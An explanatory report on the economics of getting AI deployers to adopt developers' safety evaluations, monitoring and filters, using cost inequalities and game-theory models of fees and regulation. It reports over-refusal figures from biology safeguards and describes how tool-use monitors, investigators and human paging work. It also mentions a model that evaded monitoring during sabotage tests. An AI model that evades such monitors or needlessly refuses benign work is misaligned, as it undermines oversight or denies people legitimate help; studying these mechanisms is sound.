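# Incentives for organisations that deploy AI models to use the developer's safety evaluations and monitoring

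## What deployers are asked to adopt and what it costs them

Developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) and sell access to them. Deployers are organisations that use these models in their own products or services, such as a hospital that uses one to draft letters or a bank that uses one to answer customers. Developers can also offer deployers safety evaluations (structured tests of how a model or an application built on it can cause harm), monitoring (checks on inputs, outputs or actions during real use) and safeguards (filters, instructions or restrictions that block harmful behaviour).

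Deployers have reasons to decline safety evaluations and monitoring, which cost money and staff time, sometimes get in the way of legitimate work, and can expose confidential data. Much of the benefit also goes to other people. If a hospital's system gives dangerous advice, the patients suffer most of the harm, while the hospital bears only the costs of lawsuits, lost business or repairs. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Prices, contract terms, liability law, insurance and public funding can all affect whether a deployer adopts a safety service by changing what it gains or loses from doing so.

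### The division of safety work

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a firm that builds software to summarise physicians' clinical notes on top of a general-purpose model. The model's developer decides on training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation. The software firm handles clinical validation, any further training on medical text, human review and error tracking. Neither company can do the whole job, because the developer cannot anticipate every clinical use and the software firm cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the base model.

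*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the same split as "distributed responsibility". It covers firms that modify a model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), but not firms that use a model unchanged. Modifying a model makes a firm's limited knowledge of it a bigger problem. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, and a firm with only partial knowledge of the underlying model may not notice. A hospital that doesn't modify its model avoids this danger, but it knows no more about the underlying model than firms that do.

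Developers also have more resources for testing than deployers do. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The search also had access to the model's internal reasoning and the safeguards' unpublished rules. No hospital could repeat a search with that much computing and access. However, OpenAI ran its benchmark tests of harmful responses on the model without the safeguards that surround it in production, so the scores apply to the model alone. A clinic still has to find out whether a drafted message about a changed dose is safe for its own patients.

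Deployers are numerous and varied. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, through which organisations use and adapt OpenAI's models, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year, according to Williams and colleagues. A developer can hardly study how each customer uses its models, so it offers standard services.

### The services on offer

The oldest kind of safeguard is the filter, which inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks material that a policy forbids. Astra comes with filters for dangerous biology and cyberattacks, and OpenAI can move accounts it is concerned about to a stricter blocking configuration.

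Evaluation tools let the deployer test its own application before and during use. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for customers who use its models through its API, covers how to design tests that measure and improve performance in production. Performance is broader than safety, and the deployer has to decide which failures to test for. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, takes more specialised skills. Gray Swan, an outside company that develops automated red-teaming tools, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

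Developers use misuse monitoring to find people who use a model to do harm. For Astra, OpenAI's systems send accounts that reach set risk thresholds to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict its access, or suspend it. If a deployer has many users, one user's misuse could lead to these measures against the whole account. OpenAI therefore lets such deployers attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic, a field that links behaviour to a particular end user, so that it can act against that user without affecting the others.

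The newest services deal with agents, systems that carry out tasks by running code, handling files or operating other software. Some let the deployer set limits, such as OpenAI Frontier, a platform for running business agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI Frontier organizes AI agents under one system* (2026) describes its identity management and permission controls, which an organisation uses to set each agent's boundaries. Another approach is for the developer to monitor the agents. When OpenAI released Astra, it began monitoring all customer traffic in which the model uses tools, looking for actions that go against the model's instructions or exceed its authority. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings.

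Deployers can decline some of these services without changing models. The safety identifier, the tests of the finished application and the permission limits on agents all require work by the deployer, which it may choose not to do. Monitoring of Astra's tool use comes with the model, so a customer who dislikes it can avoid it only by switching to another model. Incentives matter in both cases, but for bundled monitoring they affect which supplier the deployer chooses.

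### What adoption costs

Fees add to bills that already worry customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2026 that cost was the second most common concern he heard from customers, after the wish for simpler AI workflows, and that it had never come up before. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes him calling it "all of a sudden a huge issue". He was talking about the cost of AI as a whole, but customers trying to reduce that cost are unlikely to pay for an optional extra.

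The fee reflects the computing that monitoring uses, for which there is one good public estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Inference is the computation that produces a model's outputs. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word fragments in which a model writes) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's staff are paged and have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

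OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it added all other inference in which Astra uses tools. Astra was not yet on sale, so the estimate covers OpenAI's internal work, not use by deployers such as banks or hospitals. The 20% is relative to the computing used for the monitored work, not all of OpenAI's computing, and the company noted that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. If, hypothetically, tool use made up a quarter of a deployer's computing and the same 20% applied to it, the deployer's total computing would rise by 5%.

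When OpenAI extended a parallel system to customers' tool-using traffic in September, it mentioned a "significant compute cost" but gave no percentage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the overhead. Deployers therefore pay no separate charge for it, though OpenAI could recover the money later through its general prices.

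Delays and false alarms are harder to price. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president who oversees safety work, told reporters before Astra's release that the added security measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the safeguarded model on biology requests, some of which it should refuse and some of which it should allow. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, against 99% for Sol, which means that refusals of benign requests rose from 10 to 47 per thousand.

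A vaccine laboratory would notice the rise in false alarms, but a hospital that drafts appointment reminders might never notice it, since SecureBio built its test requests around dangerous biology rather than ordinary traffic. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests across its broader tests, so the rise may be confined to the fields where the safeguards are tightest. Each deployer therefore has a reason to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, which is extra work.

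Staff time may well be the largest expense for many deployers, though none of these sources includes a figure for it. Staff have to connect the service, write the tests, set the permissions and answer the alerts. TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* explains that Frontier was not yet a packaged product when OpenAI launched it in February 2026, and that projects involved "forward-deployed engineers", OpenAI employees who work inside the customer's organisation to connect the platform to existing systems. HP, Uber and the insurer State Farm were among the first customers. A clinic with two people in its IT department would have far fewer staff to do this work.

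Monitoring also means that software, and occasionally a person, reads the traffic. A hospital's traffic contains names and diagnoses, and a bank's contains account details. Some customers insist on zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their inputs and outputs, but this makes it hard to investigate misuse that develops slowly. The safety identifier, a label that links requests to one person, adds a smaller disclosure. Monitoring can be designed to reveal less to the developer.

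Finally, adopting a developer's safety services can make a deployer dependent on one supplier. If the deployer moves to another company's model, the tests, permission settings and alert procedures it built around the first company's services lose some of their value. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East. A deployer whose product and safety checks depended on those models would have lost the use of both at once. Open standards, which OpenAI promised for Frontier, reduce the problem, but a deployer that switches still has to test its application on the new model.

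### The adoption condition

A simple inequality brings these costs together with the benefits. A deployer that cares only about its own expected gains and losses adopts a safety service if

p × r × L × s + d > c

Here p is the chance of a harmful incident in a year without the service, and r is the share of that chance which the service removes. L is the total harm if the incident happens, to everyone. The deployer's share of that harm is s, and the rest is the externality. Any reward for adopting goes into d, and c is the yearly cost of adoption, with fees, delay, false alarms, staff time, disclosure and dependence all turned into money. Society as a whole counts all the harm, whoever suffers it, so for society the service is worth having if p × r × L > c. (This treats the whole of c as resources used up. A fee that exceeds the developer's cost of supplying the service is partly a transfer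 from one company to another, and society loses less than c.)

In an invented example, a hospital group uses a model to draft messages to patients. The chance of a serious incident, such as a run of messages with wrong advice about medicines, is 2% a year. The developer offers monitoring that would halve that chance. An incident would do $50 million of total harm, of which the hospital group would bear 20%. Adopting the monitoring costs $250,000 a year. There is no reward, so d is zero.

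The monitoring costs $250,000 a year and prevents an expected 2% × 50% × $50 million = $500,000 of harm. But the hospital group's own share of that saving is only 20%, or $100,000, so it declines the monitoring, and society forgoes a net gain of $250,000 a year. The adoption gap is the difference between the hospital group's cost and its own benefit, which here is $150,000. The term applies only where society's benefit exceeds the cost. If the monitoring prevented just $200,000 of harm, the hospital group would be right to refuse it and there would be no adoption gap.

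How far would each quantity have to move, with the others held still, before the hospital group broke even?

| Quantity | In the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident, p | 2% | 5% |
| Share of the chance removed, r | 50% | 125% (impossible) |
| Total harm, L | $50 million | $125 million |
| Deployer's share of the harm, s | 20% | 50% |
| Reward, d | $0 | $150,000 |
| Cost, c | $250,000 | $100,000 |

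The row for r shows that even perfect monitoring, which removed the whole risk, would be worth only $200,000 to the hospital group, so a developer cannot close this gap by improving the technology alone. The price has to fall, or the hospital group has to receive a reward or bear more of the harm.

Deployers will find these quantities hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Without a record of incidents, deployers can only guess p and L. The value of r usually comes from the developer, which has an interest in reporting a high one. OpenAI itself reported that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected when testers instructed it to evade monitoring, which is a reason for caution.

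Some of d may already exist without any special scheme. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which more than 75% of respondents who used responsible-AI tools for risk management said the tools had helped in areas such as data privacy, customer experience and trust. Over 30% of respondents named the lack of governance and risk-management solutions as the top barrier to adopting AI. If these figures are right, part of the market wants these services for its own reasons. But the survey carries Microsoft's name, Microsoft sells such tools, and people who have bought a tool tend to speak well of it. The survey is therefore only weak evidence of a benefit, and it doesn't measure that benefit in dollars.

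The inequality also treats p as fixed, but the deployer's own conduct affects it. Suppose the hospital group adopts the monitoring and the chance of an incident falls from 2% to 1%, but its nurses then check the drafts less carefully, which raises the chance to 1.5%. That increase adds $250,000 a year in expected harm, of which the hospital group bears only $50,000. If the lighter checking saves more than $50,000 of nurses' time, the hospital group gains overall, while the monitoring now prevents only as much harm as it costs. This is moral hazard, taking less care because someone else bears the loss, and any incentive that lowers s encourages it.

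Deployers also differ in p, their chance of an incident, and they usually know more about their own risk than the developer does. Suppose a second hospital group is identical to the first except that its chance of an incident is 6%. Its own benefit from the monitoring is $300,000, so at a cost of $250,000 it signs up and the first group does not. An offer's tendency to attract riskier or safer customers because the seller cannot tell them apart is called adverse selection. This is tolerable for a service that only provides monitoring, since the monitoring goes where it prevents the most harm. It becomes expensive if the developer also promises to cover losses at a price based on the average customer. An offer that requires full access to a deployer's records may instead attract mainly careful organisations with the least to hide.

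## How fee bargaining between developer and deployers shapes spending on safety

The developer's fee and the safety of its model affect each other, though the adoption condition treats both as fixed. A developer that makes its model safer can charge more for it, and a deployer that expects to do much of the safety work itself will pay less. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much a profit-seeking developer and several competing deployers would each spend on safety. The paper is purely theoretical and uses no data on actual contracts, so it can show the direction of an incentive and what that direction depends on, but not how large the incentive is in any real market.

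### The order of play

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it may give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which harms the agency's reputation or leads to penalties. Safety training makes such accidents rarer. The developer can do this training with synthetic or public data, and each agency can add more with its own private data.

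The game has four stages:

1. The developer enters the market and chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety training of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce, which economists call Cournot competition.

At every stage, each company maximises its own profit given what has already happened. The developer spends money on safety before it negotiates the fee. Bargaining then splits the gain from a deal according to bargaining power, with the developer receiving a share φ between 0 and 1. The developer can charge only for what its safety spending is now worth to the deployer. It cannot justify a higher fee by what it spent, because it bears that cost whether or not the deal goes through.

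A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

c_i = a + b / (k_i + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. Deployer i collects k_i data points for safety training, and the developer collects n, which Tsoy scales so that n = 1 means no extra training. The exponent β describes how quickly more data reduces accidents, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the developer's data carries over to the deployer's task. If ρ is 0.5, the developer has to quadruple its data to double its contribution. But the developer's data helps every deployer, including those that gain nothing from the data deployer i collects for itself.

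### What each side spends

A deployer pays λ for each data point it collects. The return depends on A, the rate at which its profit falls as its cost per unit rises. Weighing one against the other gives the deployer's rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The deployer wants a total safety level of k_m, whoever supplies it. The developer has already supplied n^ρ, so the deployer adds the difference, or nothing if n^ρ exceeds k_m.

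The value of A comes from the market in which the deployers compete:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq* / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))), where q* = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

There are m deployers and M customers. Running the model costs the developer w for each unit that a deployer sells. The similarity of the deployers' products is γ, which is between 0 and 1. Each deployer sells q* units per customer. Prices are scaled so that no customer would pay more than 1 for a unit.

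The developer's rule is

n* = max(1, min(n_s, n_b)), where

n_s = (m × φMq*/B × ρλ/λp)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (m × φMq*/B × ρβbA/λp)^(1/(1+ρβ))

The developer's cost per data point is λp. The value n_s applies while the deployers still do some safety training of their own. In this case, extra work by the developer saves the deployers money but leaves total safety unchanged. Once the developer does so much that the deployers stop, n_b applies, and extra work by the developer reduces accidents.

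B depends on the type of fee. With a subscription, the deployer pays the running cost of its usage plus a lump sum, and B equals Mq*. With a token fee, the deployer pays for each token the model processes, and B equals A. Since A is always larger than Mq*, the developer invests less under token fees whenever it invests at all.

### A worked case

This example uses invented numbers. Two deployers (m = 2) have moderately similar products (γ = 0.5) and a million customers. The basic cost a + w is 0.5, b is 0.01 and β is 1. A data point costs a deployer 1 (λ = 1) and the developer 0.1 (λp = 0.1), but the developer's data transfers imperfectly (ρ = 0.5). The two sides have equal bargaining power (φ = 0.5), and the fee is a subscription.

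Each deployer then sells q* = 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 per customer, or 200,000 units. A is 213,333, so k_m is the square root of 0.01 × 213,333, about 46.2. The level that would maximise the combined profits of the developer and deployers is lower, at 40.

The deployers exceed this level because each wants to take customers from the other. If one deployer cuts its unit cost by 0.001, its profit rises by about 213, but its rival loses about 53, so the industry gains only 160. The deployer ignores both its rival's loss and the customers' gain of another 120 from lower prices and higher output. Market welfare, which Tsoy defines as profits plus customers' gains, is highest at a safety level of about 53. The deployers therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but less than would maximise market welfare.

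With more competition, safety spending can also exceed the level that maximises market welfare. This happens when γ²(m − 1) + γ exceeds 2, where m is the number of deployers. That is impossible with two deployers, but with ten it happens once γ passes about 0.42.

Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and Tsoy adds this harm only in an appendix. Suppose each deployer bears a fifth of the avoidable harm, as the hospital group did in the earlier example, and its customers bear the rest without compensation. If better training could in principle remove all of the customers' harm, the best total level in the worked case rises from 53 to about 104, more than double what the deployers choose. Competition moves deployers toward the best level, but it falls far short of offsetting the externality.

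At n = 25, one more data point would save each deployer 0.1 in training of its own, or 0.2 for the two together. The developer captures half of that saving through its fees, which just covers the data point's cost of 0.1, so it stops at 25. The industry as a whole would benefit from more data until the combined saving from one more data point falls to 0.1, at n = 100.

The deployers make up for the developer's underinvestment. With n at 25, the developer contributes 5 to total safety and each deployer adds 41.2. With n at 100, the developer would contribute 10 and each deployer would add 36.2. Total safety is 46.2 in both cases, but the combined bill is about 3% lower at the higher level, at 82.3 instead of 84.8. The underinvestment therefore wastes a little money in this case but causes no extra accidents.

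Moving from 25 to 100 would reduce the developer's profit by 2.5 and raise the deployers' combined profit by 5, so together the deployers could compensate the developer for the extra work. But each deployer negotiates alone, after the developer has invested, and neither has a reason to pay for work that also benefits its rival. A joint contract signed in advance, or some form of payment by results, could in principle solve this.

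Token fees make the problem slightly worse. They raise the deployer's cost per sale, so it produces less and loses customers to its rival. In the worked case, each dollar that the developer collects through token fees costs the deployer about $1.07. The developer can therefore extract less of the value of its safety work and invests about 22 instead of 25. With ten deployers and γ at 0.9, the same dollar would cost a deployer about $1.66. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, describe usage-based fees as the normal way of charging deployers for a fine-tuned model. If they are right, the usual pricing gives developers the weaker incentive to invest in safety.

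The number of deployers changes the picture more than the type of fee does. Keeping everything else in the worked case the same, Tsoy's formulas give these results:

| Deployers | Developer's level, n | Best n for industry profit | Each deployer's own training, k | Total safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| 10 | 625 | 947 | 5.8 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 916 | 555 | 0 | 30.3 |

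A developer with more customers collects a fee from each of them for the same data, so it does a larger share of the safety work. Total safety still falls as the number of deployers rises from two to ten, because each deployer sells less and has less profit to protect. With twenty deployers, the developer invests more than would be best for the industry, because each deployer values safety partly for the customers it takes from rivals, and the developer collects part of that value in fees. Its investment is still below the level of about 1,300 that would maximise market welfare. In the model, whether the developer underinvests in safety therefore depends on the number of customers, their bargaining power and whose benefit counts.

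Qian and colleagues also model one developer and two competing deployers, but they study product quality in general and include separate prices for fine-tuning and for running the AI model. In their model, stronger price competition lowers the return on a better product, so deployers may fine-tune on less data. Policies that promote price competition benefit consumers in this model only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Tsoy's deployers also have less to invest when competition cuts their profits, but their wish to undercut each other encourages them to invest more. Neither model has been tested against market data, and the effect of competition on safety spending is still unknown.

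### Floors, audits, fines and subsidies

A regulator can act on the developer, the deployers or the costs either of them faces. The table applies each of Tsoy's policies to the worked case.

| Policy | Developer's level, n | Each deployer's own training, k | Total safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| Deployers must reach a total level of 53 | 25 | 48 | 53 |
| Audits require n = 100 from the developer | 100 | 36.2 | 46.2 |
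| Fines double the avoidable accident cost | 25 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| A subsidy halves the deployers' training cost | 6 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| A subsidy halves the developer's training cost | 100 | 36.2 | 46.2 |

A safety floor for deployers has no effect unless it is higher than 46.2, the level they would choose anyway. Above that level, it raises safety and lowers the industry's profits. Any floor between 46.2 and about 60.6 improves market welfare, and a floor of 53 improves it most. If the floor is too strict, deployers may give up the model, which could reduce the number of AI products instead of making them safer.

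In this case, audits of the developer do not increase total safety, because each deployer cuts its own training by as much as the developer's contribution rises. Audits do make safety cheaper, but they would make the products safer only if the required level were above about 2,130, where the developer alone supplies all the safety the deployers want. At that level, the developer might prefer to leave the market.

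Fines raise safety, but the deployers do all of the extra work. The developer's safety level, n_s, does not depend on the cost of accidents, b, so doubling that cost does not change it. Tsoy also considers making the developer liable, but in his model, merely splitting existing accident costs between the two sides changes only the fee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead follows the older economic view that any party that does not bear accident costs will underinvest in safety.

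A subsidy that halves the deployers' training cost raises total safety to 65.3, at a public cost of about 63. It also makes the developer's data less valuable to the deployers, and the developer cuts its level from 25 to about 6. A subsidy that halves the developer's cost requires only about 5 of public money. It doesn't raise total safety, but it solves the deployers' collective-action problem. The developer and deployers together gain about 7.5, so the government could recover the subsidy by taxing them and still leave them better off. If the deployers were doing no training of their own, subsidising the developer would also raise total safety.

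The cheapest policy in the table may therefore be the least useful to a government that wants fewer accidents. Fines and floors need little public money but reduce the profit from using AI. Subsidies to deployers raise both safety and profits at taxpayers' expense.

### When a weak floor lowers safety

A floor that is too low is harmless in Tsoy's model, but not in an earlier model that builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023). *Fine-Tuning Games* studies a developer (the "generalist") and one or more deployers ("domain specialists"). The two sides first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of performance, and a deployer may improve it further. In the paper's illustration, the developer gets 80% of the revenue and brings performance to 21, and the deployer raises it to 25. The revenue is then 25, of which the developer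 gets 20 and the deployer gets 5. Some deployers contribute in this way, others free-ride by selling the model without improving it, and the rest abstain from using it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety levels and a regulator who sets minimum standards. In the simplest version of the model, safety is the only attribute, and revenue equals the final safety level y. The developer pays x² to bring safety to x, and the deployer pays (y − x)² to raise it from x to y.

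With revenue split evenly and no regulation, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each side makes a profit of 0.1875. If the regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety. The deployer then has to supply the whole 0.49, which costs it 0.2401 out of revenue of 0.245. This leaves it a profit of 0.0049, just enough to stay in the market. The developer collects 0.245 at no cost, so it earns more than it did without regulation, while the product is less safe.

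When revenue is split evenly, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues proved that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, some floor backfires for every revenue split in which both sides get something. The harmful range is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game with both safety and performance, and again found that some floors backfired. These floors were just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the deployer.

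Floors for both sides can work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the deployer has to reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each side's profit rises to 0.25. The two could not sustain this by themselves. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the deployer would do best to stop at 0.75, leaving the developer a profit of only 0.125. Knowing this, the developer would stop short of 0.5. Regulation lets each side rely on the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

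Tsoy attributes the backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' model to its quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining, though the players in that model do bargain over revenue shares before anyone invests. The equations suggest a more exact explanation. Without regulation, Laufer and colleagues' deployer adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so a developer that cuts back also reduces the final revenue. A floor prevents that loss by making the deployer cover the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers already raise safety to k_m without a floor, so a low floor gives the developer no new way to shift work to them. His developer also negotiates after investing and takes a share of what is left once the deployer has paid for safety, so shifting work to the deployer reduces the developer's fees.

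Which model is closer to reality therefore depends on the contract. A large bank that negotiates its own fee resembles one of Tsoy's deployers. A clinic that pays a list price doesn't fit either model well, but it is arguably closer to the game in which weak floors backfire, since the developer won't lower its price just because the clinic has to do more testing. A rule aimed only at deployers is risky in a market with list prices, and a matching requirement for developers would reduce the risk.

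*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a game between an AI firm and a physician. As liability rises, the physician can first overuse the AI, then underuse it, and then overuse it again. In this model too, a rule aimed at the user changes what the developer builds.

### How far the results carry over

Tsoy assumes that a deployer's safety training can only make the model safer. Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less safe, as Williams and colleagues noted. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical became consistently safer, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. Tsoy's k counts data collected specifically for safety, so these findings do not refute the assumption. But if a hospital trains a model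 on both clinical text and safety examples, the clinical text may undo part of the safety training, and the hospital would then need more safety data than the formula suggests.

The model also covers only small harms. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his approximations hold only if accident costs are small compared with profits. In the worked case, each deployer earns about 40,000 before safety costs and spends about 41 on safety training. The model suits harms such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy, but it is a poor guide to spending on safeguards against biological weapons or large cyberattacks, where a single failure could do more harm than a deployer could pay for.

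The model also has only one developer. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that rivals would lower the developer's fees without changing anyone's safety investment, because they only improve a deployer's alternatives if it refuses the deal. This holds only if switching developers is costly. Otherwise, price competition would remove the developers' profits until all but one left the market. The threat of a new entrant is more serious. If an entrant could offer the same safety level at cost, the developer in the worked case would make zero profit with subscription fees and a loss with token fees. It would then seem to have little reason to keep investing 25.

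The policy results depend on perfect enforcement, meaning that audits measure safety correctly and fines are large enough to ensure compliance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprising variation in safety test results after seemingly minor changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so an auditor could pass or fail the same deployer largely by chance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that compliance with the EU AI Act's detailed process rules tends to become box-ticking. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated companies reduce their formal exposure and push risk on to users and intermediaries. If so, a safety floor of 53 may result in actual safety well below 53.

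In Tsoy's model, "safety investment" means training data, which a company buys in advance. Monitoring instead costs money every time the AI model runs. OpenAI, for example, estimated that its internal system needs roughly 20% extra computing. In Tsoy's equations, the expense of monitoring would belong in the running cost w, and a higher w reduces output and the deployers' own safety spending. An evaluation prevents no harm until someone acts on the result. Tsoy does not apply his model to monitoring or evaluations, so doing so is an inference.

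The inference is most plausible for work that a developer does once and many deployers can use, such as a set of tests for medical advice or a detector for dangerous requests. The developer pays for this work in advance, each deployer saves some testing of its own, and the developer recovers only part of that saving in later fee negotiations. The inference is much less plausible for permission settings that a deployer has to write for its own agents. It does not apply to monitoring that mainly protects outsiders, because a deployer will not pay a higher fee for that however the two sides bargain.

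## Discounts, free tools and payment by results

A developer can encourage a deployer to adopt a safety service by charging less for it. In the earlier example, adopting monitoring cost the hospital group $150,000 a year more than the group itself gained, so a discount of that size would persuade it to sign up. Whether the developer would offer the discount depends on what it gains from the monitoring.

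### When a discount pays for itself

Suppose the developer also bears 20% of the harm from an incident, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation. Monitoring that prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year then saves the developer $100,000. The developer would offer a discount of at most $100,000, but the hospital group needs at least $150,000. Together they save $200,000 from monitoring that costs $250,000, so any discount leaves at least one of them worse off.

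If s_D is the developer's share of the harm, a deal can benefit both sides only if

p × r × L × (s + s_D) ≥ c

With the numbers above, a discount can benefit both the developer and the deployer only if together they bear more than half the harm. At exactly half, they break even. If the developer bore 35% instead of 20%, it would save $175,000, and any discount between $150,000 and $175,000 would leave both better off.

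This calculation treats the whole $250,000 as a real cost. If $80,000 of it were the developer's profit margin, the real cost would be $170,000, less than the joint saving of $200,000. The developer could then give the full $150,000 discount, lose $70,000 on the service and still gain $30,000 overall because of the harm it avoids. Other benefits to the developer have the same effect. In the original case, data or future business worth $50,000 would make a deal possible.

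Discounts also go to customers who would have bought the service anyway. When the developer bears 35% of the harm, a $150,000 discount earns it $25,000 for each customer that adopts because of the discount, and costs it $150,000 for each customer that would have adopted regardless. The discount pays for itself only if at least six of every seven recipients adopt because of it. The developer can't easily tell the two groups apart, and every customer has a reason to say it is about to cancel.

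A discount for using a service can also go to customers who barely use it. The developer can see that monitoring is switched on and how many alerts it sends, but usually not whether a nurse read an alert before sending the message. A hospital group could collect the discount, ignore the alerts and avoid most of the cost of monitoring, which is staff time.

### Free tools and defaults

OpenAI lets API customers use its moderation endpoint for free and pays for the computing itself. The endpoint classifies text and images by type of harm, such as violence, harassment or self-harm. Using it does not count towards customers' monthly usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* shows that at launch the offer covered only content generated with OpenAI's own API, so it also gave customers a small reason to buy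 OpenAI's models.

Even when moderation is free, the deployer has to request the scores and decide what to do with them, because the model generates its answer as usual. OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. If a deployer displays text while the model is still writing, the scores arrive only after the full answer is ready, when the user may already have read it. OpenAI can count the requests for scores, but any blocking happens in the deployer's software. A deployer could therefore request scores for every message, ignore them all and still tell an auditor that it uses moderation.

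Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges for comparable filters. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, AWS's measure of how much text it checks. A deployer that filtered 100 million units a year would have paid $75,000 before the cut and $15,000 after it. The $60,000 saving is less than half of the hospital group's adoption gap. *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists content filters in Europe at about €0.26 per 1,000 units, while filters that only match words or fixed patterns are free. Metered prices also give deployers a reason to check less, because a company can halve its bill by filtering what users type but not the model's answers.

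Developers can avoid this problem by including the safeguard in the model's price and switching it on by default. Microsoft applies default safety policies, including content filters and protection against prompt injection, to every Azure OpenAI model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. A volunteer moderator on a Microsoft forum said that the default filter has no additional cost, while Microsoft's separate Content Safety service charges by usage (Singh, 2025, *Are we charged of the customized or the defaultV2 content filter*). Customised protection may not be free, because Microsoft's Guardrails feature, which has no charge of its own, relies on Content Safety models.

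Bundling, unlike a discount, charges the customer for monitoring whether or not it uses it. Suppose $160,000 of the hospital group's $250,000 cost is the monitoring fee, and the developer moves that fee into the price of the model. Turning monitoring off would then save the hospital group only the other $90,000, which covers staff time and false alarms. Its own benefit from monitoring is $100,000, so it keeps monitoring on.

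However, all the developer's customers, including a clinic that uses the model only to draft appointment reminders, now share the $160,000, and some may move to a cheaper model without the monitoring. If the two companies bear only 40% of the harm, together they still lose $50,000 a year, and a developer that cares only about profit would prefer to leave the monitoring out. Bundling is more attractive to the developer when serving everyone costs less per customer, or when the developer bears much of the harm itself, as it might if its model helped someone carry out a large cyberattack.

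A deployer that can adjust a default filter may loosen it until it rarely blocks anything, while still reporting that the filter is on. This is easier to detect than an ignored alert because the developer can see the filter's settings.

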